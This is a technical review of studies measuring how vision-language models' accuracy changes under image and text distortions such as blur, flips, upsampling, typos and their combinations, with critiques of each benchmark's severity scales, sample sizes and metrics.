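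Usama and colleagues explain the effects of different distortions by arguing that attention in a transformer works like a weighted average, which favours low frequencies. These carry an image's broad shapes and gradual changes in brightness, while high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. This would explain why JPEG compression, which removes mostly high frequencies, does little harm. They also use it to explain why impulse noise hurts performance, but favouring low frequencies should help a model ignore high-frequency noise. They did not measure which frequencies the encoder passes on, so their explanation remains a hypothesis that can fit too many results.

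The detail a question needs is a better starting point, but the strength of the distortion also matters. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 28% of its GQA score to pixelation at severity 5 in this study. In Ishmam and colleagues' tests on VQAv2, the same model lost 8% at the same nominal severity (from 78.3% to 71.7%). GQA questions may need finer detail, but a difference this large suggests that the two studies also used pixel blocks of different sizes relative to the image.

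### Tests from 2026

The M-VQA challenge, a contest at ACM Multimedia 2026, covers more distortions than any of these studies. The organisers' *Machine-oriented Visual Media Quality Assessment* argues that existing measures of image quality describe how an image looks to people, while robots and other machines now need images that are good enough for their tasks. An image could look poor to a person and still contain everything a model needs to answer a question, or look good and lack something the model needs.

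The M-VQA Challenge describes its dataset as having 400 original images and 12,000 distorted ones, with 30 types of distortion at five levels numbered 4 to 8. Since 12,000 is 30 times 400, each image probably appears once under each distortion, at only one level. If the images are split evenly across levels, each combination of distortion and level has 80 images, so one question changes accuracy by 1.25 percentage points. Comparing level 4 with level 8 would also mean comparing different photographs, some of which may have easier questions. The organisers' page mentions 12 models, but the dataset description doesn't give their scores.

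A smaller study, *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026), tested whether compressed models are more sensitive to blur. Developers compress models to fit them on phones, vehicles and other devices, either by training a smaller network or by storing each weight with fewer bits (quantisation). Erol compared SmolVLM2, which has 500 million parameters stored in 16 bits each, with a 4-bit version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. On 2,000 clean VQAv2 questions, SmolVLM2 scored 47.8% and Qwen2.5-VL scored 55.6% under a looser matching rule than the official one.

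For the blur test, Erol chose 100 captioning and VQA examples that both models had answered correctly. He applied a mild Gaussian blur that mixes each pixel only with others up to two pixels away. Both models fell from 100% to 97%. The 95% confidence interval for each drop runs from 0 to 7 points, and the interval for the ratio of the small model's drop to the big model's runs from 0 to 5. The blur may therefore have had no effect on the small model, or several times the effect it had on the big one. The test also excluded harder images, where blur would be more likely to change an answer.

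Erol then ran two more versions of Qwen2.5-VL on the same examples:

| Model | Precision | Clean | Blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM2-500M | 16-bit | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16-bit | 81% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16-bit | 97% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4-bit | 100% | 97% |

In the last two rows, both versions scored 97% on the blurred images, which was a drop of three points for the 4-bit version and no change for the 16-bit version. He reads this as a sign that quantisation makes the model more sensitive to blur, but the way he chose the examples could produce the difference by itself. He used 100 examples that the 4-bit version had answered correctly, so any change in its score had to be a drop. The 16-bit version started with three mistakes, so its score could rise or fall.

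## When a stronger distortion does not mean a larger drop

*VLM-RobustBench* uses 49 types of distortion to challenge the assumption that more visible damage makes a question harder, which underlies the numbered severities in distortion tests. The types include blur, noise, weather and compression, as well as rotation, resizing, covered areas, text overlays, flips and colour inversion. The graded types have low, mid and high settings. The main comparison covers nine generative models with 4 to 30 billion parameters from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. The models answered each question from MMBench and MMMU-Pro with a single letter.

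Reducing brightness to a tenth, which leaves a picture almost black, lowered MMBench accuracy by an average of 1.6 points. The weakest glass blur lowered it by 8.1. These are average drops, in points, for some of the most harmful settings:

| Distortion | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Upsampling, high | 30.7 | 8.7 |
| Elastic warping, high | 25.3 | 8.6 |
| Zoom blur, high | 11.7 | 9.0 |
| Vertical flip | 10.3 | 4.2 |
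| Colour inversion | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Glass blur, low | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| Horizontal flip | 6.9 | 3.6 |

Upsampling lowered individual models' MMBench scores by 26 to 34 points. *VLM-RobustBench* concludes from such results that current models understand content well but are fragile when a distortion disturbs an image's spatial structure.

The brightness figure is uncertain. A separate breakdown gives an average drop of 4.0 points for the three Qwen3-VL models, although only 3.1% of their answers changed from right to wrong. The net drop cannot exceed that share, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Even a 4-point drop would be smaller than the drop from weak glass blur.

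### How strong "high" is

Comparing high brightness reduction with low glass blur makes sense only if the levels mean roughly the same thing for both. In *VLM-RobustBench* they do not, as a comparison with the ImageNet-C presets shows:

| Distortion | VLM-RobustBench: low, mid, high | ImageNet-C: levels 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation | 0.02, 0.06, 0.10 | 0.08 to 0.38 |
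| JPEG quality | 80, 50, 20 | 25 to 7 |
| Zoom blur, largest enlargement | 1.02, 1.06, 1.10 | 1.10 to 1.30 |
| Glass blur, blur width in pixels | 0.5, 0.9, 1.3 | 0.7 to 1.5 |

The high settings for noise, JPEG compression and zoom blur are close to ImageNet-C's level 1 or 2, while the high setting for glass blur is between levels 4 and 5. The strongest JPEG setting lowered the scores of the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models by less than one point, but it is barely stronger than the mildest JPEG setting in ImageNet-C.

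Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, tested a much wider range of noise. They trained a small network to connect an existing image encoder to GLM-5.3, a language model that otherwise handles only text. On a sample of 180 MMMU-Pro questions, accuracy changed as follows:

| Noise, standard deviation | Change | Brightness multiplied by | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
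| 0.10 | 0.0 points | 1.5 | −1.1 points |
| 0.25 | −5.6 | 3 | +1.1 |
| 0.50 | −9.4 | 6 | −11.7 |
| 1.00 | −19.4 | 12 | −16.7 |

Lee and colleagues had picked the two strongest settings using this sample, so they checked them on the other 1,550 questions. The noise lowered the score by 21.4 points and the brightening lowered it by 17.5. Noise therefore looks harmless in a test that stops at 0.10, even though it is very harmful at 1.00.

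A stronger distortion of the same type usually causes a larger drop. Averaged over the 42 graded types in *VLM-RobustBench*, the drop on MMBench grows from 0.7 points at low severity to 1.9 at mid and 4.6 at high. On MMMU-Pro it grows from 0.4 to 0.9 and 1.7.

Among individual models and distortions, a lower severity level did more harm than the next one up in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. Many of these reversals are probably due to chance. If severity had no effect, the drops at the three levels would fall in random order and include a reversal five times out of six. On MMMU-Pro's 532 questions, the standard error of a typical low-severity drop is about 0.9 points, larger than the average difference between neighbouring levels. The paper rules out sampling variance because the random seeds were fixed, but fixed seeds only make a run repeatable, and another 532 questions would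 still produce some different reversals.

### Why weak glass blur might do more harm

Glass blur is the clearest exception, since the average drop on MMBench shrinks at every step in all four families:

| Family | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 10.7 | 8.2 | 5.5 |
| InternVL3.5 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Molmo2 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 6.1 |

The drop shrank from low to mid severity for eight of the nine models on MMBench and for all nine on MMMU-Pro. The pattern is too consistent to dismiss as noise, but all the models saw the same distorted pictures, so the pictures could be the cause.

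*VLM-RobustBench* offers an explanation based on patches, the small squares that most current image encoders turn into vectors. Glass blur and elastic warping move pixels around inside a patch, so its vector may no longer resemble those the encoder learned from, whereas brightness changes and compression leave the pixels in place.

Several of the benchmark's results do not fit the explanation that rearranging pixels does the harm. Glass blur did less harm when it was stronger. Solarisation, which inverts only the brighter colour values, moves no pixels but lowered scores by 5.6 points at low severity and about 10 at high. Strong shot noise also moves no pixels, and it lowered the scores of Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5 by more than 12 points each. Rotating a picture by 30 degrees changes what every patch contains, yet it lowered Qwen3-VL-30B's score on MMBench by no more than 5.7 points. A direct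 test would compare encoders that use different patch sizes or no patches.

Erol suggests another architectural cause. Models that adapt to an image's resolution may keep fine detail that encoders with a fixed input size lose under blur. His blur test was too small to check this.

The code that applies the distortion could also explain the pattern. In ImageNet-C, glass blur's pixel-swap distance and blur width both change with the level. *VLM-RobustBench* lists only the blur width. If the swaps stay the same at every level, a wider blur would smooth over the scrambled pixels. At a width of 0.5, an adjacent pixel gets 14% as much weight as the central one, so the scrambled texture stays crisp. At 1.3 it gets 74%, and much of the texture averages out. The "high" picture would then look blurrier to a person but contain less of the jagged detail that disrupts the encoder. Varying the swap distance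 and blur width separately would show whether this explanation is right.

The same uncertainty affects the comparison with retrieval, where Qiu and colleagues found that glass blur was one of the mildest distortions. They used the ImageNet-C recipe, older models and photographs of everyday scenes. MMMU-Pro includes diagrams and tables, where a few displaced pixels can alter a digit. The effect of a swap over two pixels also depends on image size. The contrast is therefore not evidence that newer models are more sensitive to glass blur. Testing this would require running older and newer models on the same distorted images and questions.

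### Upsampling and flips

Upsampling is a surprising candidate for the most harmful distortion, because enlarging a picture smoothly keeps everything in it and models usually resize their input anyway. The program may crop the enlarged picture back to its original size, which could explain the drop. *VLM-RobustBench* neither states this nor rules it out. The three levels enlarge by factors of 1.5, 3 and 6, so cropping would leave 44%, 11% and 3% of the picture's area. The average drops of 3, 16 and 31 points would fit such a loss. In that case, many questions would be about things no longer in the picture, and the drop would measure missing content instead of sensitivity to resizing.

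Flips and colour inversion can change the right answer, as the cup and banana examples showed, but *VLM-RobustBench* keeps the original answers. It therefore marks a model wrong for correctly saying that a mirrored car faces left. Flips also make writing harder to read. Inversion has a much smaller effect on MMMU-Pro, perhaps only because fewer of its questions ask about colours.

To separate the two possibilities for rotation, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort questions by whether turning the picture should change the answer. They then rotated each picture in steps of 30 degrees. Answers changed more often for questions about direction or position in the frame, as they should. But many also changed for questions such as "Is the man wearing a gray suit?", whose correct answer stays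 the same.

The sorting was not perfect. The group for which rotation should matter includes a question about whether a woman in a mural has her right arm outstretched, even though rotating the image does not change the answer. Still, the result suggests that part of the drop under a vertical flip reflects real sensitivity to orientation. Splitting the questions the same way for flips would show how large that part is.

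### Shifts of a few pixels

Rosenfeld and colleagues also tested changes that remove almost nothing from the picture. They shifted pictures sideways by 4 to 16 pixels, and the pixels pushed off one edge reappeared at the other. Their main dataset was NaturalBench, which pairs each question with two images that require different answers, so a model cannot succeed by ignoring the picture.

| Model | Answers changed by a single shift | Pictures with a changed answer after at least one shift |
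|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 11% |
| InternVL | 5% | 14% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 5% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% |

The results for the last two models cover only 560 pictures. The right-hand column is higher partly because each picture had eight chances to produce a change. The figures measure changes in the answer, not losses of accuracy, since a shift can also correct a wrong answer.

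Qwen2.5-VL-7B probably could not reliably answer most of the unstable questions even before the images were changed. It answered 78.7% of the original questions correctly. On the 71% of questions for which visual changes did not alter its answer, it scored 88%. Its accuracy on the other 29% must therefore have been about 56%, little better than guessing between two options. Its confidence on these questions does not always stay near 50%, though. In one example, about whether a picture shows two monarch butterflies, the probability of "yes" swung widely from one shift to the next.

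Shifting a picture by a few pixels gives most patches new contents without scrambling anything. A single shift changed only 4% to 8% of answers, some of them for the better, so new patch contents alone seem unlikely to explain a net loss of 8 points under weak glass blur.

A distortion's effect also depends on how the model prepares its input. Shrinking images to 90% of their size changed 8% of answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B but only 2% from LLaVA-1.5, which resizes its input to a fixed resolution and so largely undoes the shrinking.

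### When distortion raises accuracy

Some models score higher on distorted images than on clean ones. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B did so in 74% of the settings in *VLM-RobustBench*, which the paper takes as a sign that the model makes little use of the image. A simpler possibility is that the clean run scored slightly low by chance. The average gain was only about half a point, or two to three questions, and every comparison uses the same clean run, so one slightly low score would make most of the distorted runs look like improvements.

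Lee and colleagues saw a similar pattern with GLM-5.3. Three mild noise settings and three reductions in saturation all raised accuracy, by 0.4 to 1.9 points. The confidence interval for each gain included zero, and the researchers attribute the gains to variation between runs.

In *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue that some gains are real. They applied Gaussian noise, motion blur, defocus blur, snow and fog to images from several benchmarks. The table compares accuracy on clean images with average accuracy under the five distortions. MathVista tests mathematical reasoning about figures, and ScienceQA contains school science questions.

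| Model | MathVista | ScienceQA, questions with images | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 23.3% → 24.4% | 64.9% → 64.6% | 58.2% → 55.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 26.5% → 28.0% | 71.3% → 71.7% | 63.8% → 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 61.6% → 57.0% | 79.3% → 76.0% | 77.9% → 63.9% |

LLaVA-1.6 had the largest gain on MathVista, 4.2 points under fog. The more accurate Qwen2.5-VL did not gain on any of these three tests, and every model lost accuracy when it had to read text.

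Xing and colleagues propose that distortion removes distracting detail and makes the model concentrate on relevant parts of the image. To test this, they measured how strongly each region influenced LLaVA-1.5's answer, relative to its influence on a general description of the image. On ScienceQA, this relative attention generally became more concentrated as the distortion grew stronger. But more concentrated attention did not reliably produce better answers. LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy on ScienceQA's image questions fell slightly, and by more than a point under snow and fog.

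Guessing explains part of the pattern. Suppose that a distortion makes a model guess again on a share r of multiple-choice questions with K options, chosen regardless of whether its original answers were right. If its clean accuracy is a, the expected change is:

change in accuracy = r × (1/K − a)

With four options and r = 20%, a model with a clean accuracy of 23.3% would gain 0.3 points because it already scores below the 25% expected from guessing, while one at 61.6% would lose 7.3 points. This is only a rough guide, since MathVista also has questions without options, and it does not account for a gain of four points. It does explain why gains are easier to find in weak models.

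The study also tested whether cleaning the distorted images with restoration software helped. After restoration, Qwen2.5-VL scored exactly 0% on ScienceQA's image questions for all five distortions. This is more likely a fault in the test than a genuine result, so these figures are little evidence of whether models prefer damaged pictures.

### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy can also rise while support for the right answers weakens. Sui and colleagues built the BENCH-C test to measure this. They kept 849 of 4,000 multiple-choice questions, choosing ones that covered varied content and on which three small models changed their answers under distortion. They then tested 13 models under 19 distortions at five levels. Because the questions were chosen partly for changed answers, the results show how answers change but not how often they change in ordinary use.

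BENCH-C uses the probability pₖ that a model gives each of the K options. It measures uncertainty by entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and also checks whether the model's confidence suits the result:

uncertainty S = −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log K

mismatch C = | correct − largest p |

Here "correct" is 1 if the most probable option is right and 0 if it is wrong. A confident right answer has a low mismatch and a confident wrong one a high mismatch. The Robustness Alignment Score (RAS) combines the changes from the clean to the distorted image, ΔS and ΔC:

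RAS = −ΔC − [ΔC]₊ × [−ΔS]₊ − [ΔS]₊ × [−ΔC]₊

The notation [x]₊ means x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The middle term penalises a model that becomes more certain while its mismatch grows. The last term reduces the credit when the mismatch shrinks but the model's uncertainty rises.

In this invented example, the first of four options is always right:

| Change in the answer | Clean probabilities | Distorted probabilities | ΔS | ΔC | RAS |
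|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays right | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | +0.24 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Wrong to right | 0.35, 0.45, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.15, 0.10 | +0.04 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Right to wrong | 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.80, 0.05, 0.05 | −0.33 | +0.30 | −0.40 |

On the first two questions, accuracy rises from 50% to 100%, but both scores are negative. In the first row, the model still answers correctly, but with much less confidence. In the third row, ΔC accounts for −0.30 of the score, and the penalty for growing certainty adds −0.33 × 0.30, or about −0.10.

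The second row also shows a weakness in the score. The probability of the right answer rises from 0.35 to 0.40, which would normally count as an improvement, but RAS is negative because a low-confidence right answer has a larger mismatch than a low-confidence wrong one.

These are the average results over all models and distortions. The last column multiplies each group's share by its score.

| Change in the answer | Share of cases | Average RAS | Contribution to overall RAS |
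|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed right | 39.9% | −0.019 | −0.008 |
| Right to wrong | 12.0% | −0.709 | −0.085 |
| Wrong to right | 4.8% | +0.462 | +0.022 |
| Stayed wrong | 43.2% | −0.021 | −0.009 |

Answers can lose support without changing, as Sui and colleagues point out, but the average loss was small. Most of the damage came from answers that changed from right to wrong, which would show up in an ordinary count. The corrected answers were not typically weak, since their mismatch improved by 0.52 on average.

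All 13 models also lost accuracy overall, by 4 to 11.5 points, and they did not include either of the LLaVA models that gained on MathVista. BENCH-C therefore shows how a gain could hide damage, but not that this happened in the visual quality paradox. Its clearest lesson is that corrected and spoiled answers should be counted separately. Distortion corrected 10% of the originally wrong answers and spoiled 23% of the originally right ones.

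### Base and aligned models

Very small samples can make a stronger distortion look less harmful. *Do Safety-Aligned Vision-Language Models Degrade Differently Under Common Image Corruptions?* tested four pairs of models, before and after further training, on only 10 or 50 questions per dataset. In one test on GQA, the base version of InternVL2.5 scored 20% under mild defocus blur and 50% under severe blur. All the accuracies in that test are multiples of 10%, which is consistent with a sample of ten questions. The standard error for a sample that small is about 15 points.

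The study's main measure divides the aligned model's errors under distortion by the base model's, so a value below 1 favours the aligned model. Unlike the relative mCE of Hendrycks and Dietterich, it does not subtract errors on clean images. Calculating the same ratio for clean images shows what difference this makes. These are averages over four datasets:

| Pair | Error ratio, clean | Error ratio, distorted |
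|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B, after and before instruction tuning | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| InternVL2.5-2B, after and before preference training | 1.13 | 1.10 |

Mireku and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning made Qwen2-VL more robust. But the tuned model already made about half as many errors on clean images, and its advantage shrank under distortion. The ratio of errors between the two InternVL2.5 models hardly changed. They warn that their other two pairs, from the Gemma family, compare trained models with raw ones that often cannot follow the question format. The Qwen pair also tests instruction tuning, not safety training specifically. The study therefore leaves open whether safety training affects robustness.

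### Reasoning models and newer systems

*VLM-RobustBench* found that, on MMMU-Pro, the version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason at length before answering lost more accuracy to distortion than the ordinary version. The ordinary version scored 35.2% on clean images and lost about 0.5 points on average, while the reasoning version scored 50.0% and lost 3.8. The reasoning version had more correct answers to lose, and it was still far more accurate on distorted images, at about 46% against 35%.

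The later version of *VLM-RobustBench*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers 15 models from five families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Its overall findings match the earlier version's, with losses of about 8 points under weak glass blur and up to 34 under resampling and warping. GPT-5.4-mini is a smaller proprietary model, and the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash versions in the pixel-shift study are older. GLM-5.3 is newer, but Lee and colleagues added a vision encoder to it and tested only noise, brightness and saturation. None of these figures covers the strongest proprietary models of late 2026.

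## Distorting the image, the text, or both

Qiu and colleagues concluded that joint image-text models are more sensitive to distorted images than to distorted text. Chen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about their adapted models. The two studies used different tasks and mixtures of distortions, and neither had a way to make a typo and a blur equally strong.

### Text distortions

Qiu and colleagues applied 16 distortions to captions. These examples start from the caption "An orange metal bowl strainer filled with apples."

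| Level | Distortions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Hitting a neighbouring key, scanning errors, and inserting, replacing, swapping or deleting letters | "bowl" becomes "bowk" |
| Word | Synonyms, extra punctuation, and inserting, swapping or deleting words | "metal" becomes "alloy" |
| Sentence | Formal, casual, passive and active rewrites, and translation into German and back | "Some apples are in an orange metal bowl strainer." |

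A program checks whether each distorted caption keeps its meaning. It turns the original and the distorted version into vectors, using a language model trained to recognise paraphrases, and measures their similarity. If the similarity is below a threshold, the program distorts the caption again, up to 100 times, and drops it from the test if no version reaches the threshold.

Images go through no such filter, so a photograph blurred beyond recognition stays in the test. The filter should remove captions garbled that badly, which makes text distortion look milder. It also misses small losses of detail that matter for retrieval. In Qiu and colleagues' example, the casual rewrite leaves out the strainer, so the caption would fit any orange metal bowl of apples.

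Chen and colleagues used the same check with 35 text distortions, some of which delete nouns or verbs. Deleting the nouns turns "How many slices of pizza are there?" into "How many of are there?" The threshold determines whether such a question stays in the test.

### The results side by side

These are relative drops. Qiu and colleagues' figures average all severities, while Chen and colleagues' cover only the highest.

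| Study | Model | Task | Image distortion | Text distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu | CLIP, zero-shot | Flickr30K retrieval | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Qiu | TCL, zero-shot | Flickr30K retrieval | 24.2% | 11.0% |
| Qiu | TCL, fine-tuned | Flickr30K retrieval | 10.0% | 5.1% |
| Qiu | TCL, fine-tuned | Visual entailment | 4.3% | 8.2% |
| Qiu | TCL, fine-tuned | NLVR2 reasoning | 4.4% | 11.0% |
| Chen | CLIP-BART, single adapter | VQAv2 | 14.2% | 22.4% |
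| Chen | CLIP-BART, single adapter | GQA | 17.5% | 32.5% |

In retrieval, most models lost more performance to image distortion than to text distortion. Zero-shot CLIP was the exception on both Flickr30K and COCO, where it lost 11.2% to image distortion and 13.4% to text distortion.

The mixture of text distortions affects this comparison. Calculating the drops on Flickr30K separately for each level gives:

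| Model | Image, average | Character | Word | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 6.5% | 15.9% | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 8.3% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| TCL, zero-shot | 24.2% | 20.2% | 6.6% | 4.2% |
| TCL, fine-tuned | 10.0% | 11.6% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| ALBEF, fine-tuned | 8.7% | 10.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% |

Four of these five models lost more performance from character errors than from image distortion. The average loss across all text distortions is lower because ten of the 16 are word changes and rewrites that do little harm. The image average also includes mild distortions, such as brightness changes, so comparing it with character errors alone is no fairer than comparing the two overall averages. But Qiu and colleagues could have reached the opposite conclusion with a benchmark that had more typos and fewer rewrites.

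Chen and colleagues' average for text distortions also combines results that vary widely by type. On VQAv2, their single adapter kept 97.7% of its clean score after sentence rewrites, 83.3% after word changes and 51.5% after character errors.

### What the task contributes

Qiu and colleagues found that image distortion reduced fine-tuned TCL's retrieval performance about twice as much as text distortion did, but in visual entailment text distortion caused about twice as large a drop as image distortion.

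Retrieval captions contain more words than are needed to identify a photograph. If a typo corrupts "strainer", the words "orange", "metal" and "apples" may still identify the right one. In image-to-text retrieval, only one of a photograph's five captions has to rank high enough.

A question can lose fewer words without harm because it also sets the task. If a typo hides "color" in "What color is the banana?", the model can't determine what to report, even from a clear picture. In entailment, the damaged word can likewise be the one that determines whether the sentence is true of the picture. Chen and colleagues give a different explanation, that language matters more than vision in these tasks because many questions can be answered without the image.

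Text distortion does little harm when the text contains little information. *SnapBench* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 retrieval models on 1,145 queries, each a photograph with a short question such as "What kind of plant is this?" The model must find the same plant among 9,085 captioned images, which include similar items from the same category. Image distortion lowered Recall@1 from 63.2% to 57.9% on average across 45 conditions. Eight text distortions left it between 63.5% and 63.9%, slightly above the clean score.

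The questions made retrieval less accurate, because a word like "plant" raises the score of every plant in the gallery. Recall@1 was 11.2 points higher on average when models compared only the photographs, without questions or captions. For GME-7B, adding text lowered Recall@1 by 7.7 points with the usual questions and by 0.2 points when specific labels such as "A tulip" replaced them. Resistance to typos on this test therefore doesn't show that a model reads damaged text well.

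### Why a typo and a blur have no common severity

Severity levels for typos usually set the probability of changing letters or words, while levels for blur set a size in pixels. In *M3-Test*, by Wan and Wang (2026), keyboard errors and blur each have four settings, and the level number shows only a setting's place in that order. Level 4 gives each eligible word a 48% chance of a wrong letter for keyboard errors, and it sets a radius of 6 pixels for blur.

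Suppose a model loses 5 points for every 10% of words with a typo and 3 points for every pixel of blur radius. If level 3 means typos in 30% of words and a blur radius of 6 pixels, the model loses 15 points to typos and 18 to blur. If the tester had set level 3 at 40% of words, the same model would lose 20 points to typos and appear more sensitive to distorted text than to distorted images.

Wan and Wang measure damage to images by differences in pixels and structure, and damage to questions by the share of characters changed. These measures have no common scale, so a tester cannot compare them directly. The tester could instead choose blur and typo levels that lower human accuracy by the same amount, then compare how much the model's performance drops at those levels. Neither Qiu and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues did this.

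Comparing models on the same distorted inputs depends less on having a common scale for image and text distortions. Wan and Wang took 469 questions that four models had all answered correctly and distorted either the image or the question, in 20 ways each. LLaVA-1.5-7B failed in 1.4% of the image tests and 2.5% of the text tests. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed more often in the image tests (3.9%) than in the text tests (2.0%), and Qwen3-VL-8B failed about equally often in both (1.7%). Stronger blur would probably have raised every model's image failure rate, but the choice of strength does not explain why LLaVA did worse with distorted text and Qwen2.5-VL with distorted images.

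The text failures are rare partly because Wan and Wang protected the words that define the task. Their program never edits question words, negations, quantities, directions, anything containing a digit, or words shorter than four characters. Two annotators examined 300 distorted questions and found the meaning intact in all of them. Chen and colleagues found much larger losses from character errors, but they were measured on a different model and only at the highest severity, so the protection is not the only difference between the two studies.

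### Additive and more-than-additive loss

Damaged photographs often come with poor questions. SnapBench found problems with both the photograph and the question in 35% of 5,000 uploads sampled from a mobile search service, with the photograph alone in 24% and with the question alone in 12%. Poor questions included those that were too short or named no object, as well as those with typos.

Chen and colleagues tested 12 combinations, pairing each of four image distortions (noise, zoom blur, JPEG compression and snow) with each of three text distortions (scanning errors, synonyms and back-translation). Distorting both inputs could lower scores more than distorting only one. Zoom blur and character errors remained the most harmful. They did not compare the drop from distorting both inputs with the sum of the drops from distorting each alone.

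*SnapBench* makes that comparison for six pairs of distortions. Let d with a subscript be the fall in Recall@1 when the program distorts the image (I), the text (T) or both (IT):

interaction = d_IT − (d_I + d_T)

An interaction of zero means that the losses add up. A positive value means that the joint loss is larger than the sum. Two of the published results show the difference:

| | Jina-V4: low light and swapped words | Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B: downscaling and deleted letters |
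|---|---|---|
| Clean Recall@1 | 65.8% | 64.6% |
| Sum of the separate falls | 7.9 points | 13.0 points |
| Fall with both distortions | 7.9 points | 27.7 points |
| Interaction | 0 points | about 15 points |
| Recall@1 with both distortions | 57.9% | 36.9% |

The separate tests predict Jina-V4's joint score exactly. For the Qwen model, they predict 51.6%, far above the actual 36.9%.

Counting individual queries shows where an interaction comes from. Suppose that a model gets 100 queries right, of which blur alone spoils 8 and a typo alone spoils 5. If no query is in both groups and nothing else goes wrong, the two together spoil 13. If 3 queries are in both groups, they spoil only 10, because a query can fail only once. But some queries may survive each distortion alone and fail under the combination, perhaps because the model made up for a vague image with the text, or the reverse. With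 9 such queries and an overlap of 3, the joint loss is 19, or 6 more than the sum. If spoiled queries stay spoiled and no wrong results become right:

interaction = new joint failures − overlap

In *SnapBench*, the falls in score from distorting the image alone and the text alone add up to 6.0 points, averaged over all models and pairs. Distorting both lowers scores by 13.6 points, an interaction of 7.6. The two GME models have average interactions above 36 points, while the average for the other 14 models is about 3.5. Five models have negative interactions, meaning that the joint fall is smaller than the sum of the separate falls.

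Some of these results are hard to believe. GME-7B's losses from compression alone and an inserted letter alone added up to 0.9 points, but it lost 48.5 points when the two were combined. Two VLM2Vec models lost accuracy on average when only the image or only the text was distorted, but scored 8 to 10 points above their clean results when both were.

CLIP's results are especially puzzling. Its score for each candidate is the average of an image similarity and a text similarity, so damage to the photograph cannot change how the model encodes the question. Two distortions can still combine to push a correct match out of first place. But based on the separate tests, compression and an inserted letter together should produce a small gain, and the joint test shows a fall of 21.8 points. A difference in how the single and joint tests were run could explain the discrepancy. Rerunning all the conditions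 with the same code and settings would show whether it does.

The researchers also report an interaction of 6.2 points for 47 real uploads with problems in both the image and the text. This result offers limited support because one query changes the score by about two points, and real uploads normally have no clean version for comparison.

They attribute the failures to fixed weighting, which prevents the models from relying more on whichever input is in better condition. Their remedy, MOOR, adjusts the weights for each query without training. It starts from the image-only ranking and gives less weight to text-based scores that conflict with it or merely repeat it. MOOR improved average retrieval performance on clean and distorted queries, but it helped less when the distortion had removed the object.

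### Failures that separate tests miss

*M3-Test* is a direct test for the new joint failures. Wan and Wang took 1,500 questions from VQAv2, GQA and OK-VQA, a dataset whose questions require outside knowledge. They applied five image distortions and five text distortions at four levels each, giving 40 separate tests and 400 combinations per question. Each combination reuses the exact image and wording from the separate tests. If a model passes both separate tests but fails the combination, the reason cannot be that the combination had a more damaging random typo.

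In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when the program either blurred the image slightly or introduced scanning errors into the question. With both changes, the model answered "Brown".

The table compares average losses in accuracy with failures on individual questions. The sum of separate losses is twice the average loss in the 40 separate tests, because 20 of them distort the image and 20 distort the text. The last column covers only questions that a model answered correctly on the clean input and in all 40 separate tests.

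| Model | Sum of separate losses | Joint loss | Questions failing at least one combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 2.7 points | 2.8 points | 61.4% of 145 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.5 points | 2.5 points | 21.3% of 550 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.2 points | 4.2 points | 28.7% of 540 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.6 points | 2.6 points | 25.8% of 658 |

The average losses are almost perfectly additive, but between a fifth and three fifths of the questions that passed every separate test failed at least one combination of image and text distortions. Overlap between the image and text failures can offset these new failures in the average, so an interaction near zero does not mean that separate tests are enough.

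The percentages are also large partly because each question was tested in 400 combinations. Only about 0.5% of Qwen2.5-VL's joint answers to these questions were wrong, and questions that failed at least once did so in about 7 of the 400 combinations. If the same number of errors had been spread randomly, about 87% of the questions would have failed at least once, instead of 28.7%, so the errors cluster on a minority of vulnerable questions.

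Random variation between runs explains few of the joint failures. When Wan and Wang reran these failures for the two Qwen models, about 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of comparable correct answers became wrong. They also reviewed 71 failures from questions with only one failed combination, where a single grading mistake would matter most, and confirmed 80% as valid.

Testing only the strongest combinations misses many failures. Among questions that passed all 25 pairs at level 4, 14.1% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.4% for Qwen3-VL failed at some weaker setting. The program generates each level separately, so a level 3 typo may hit a more important word than a level 4 typo.

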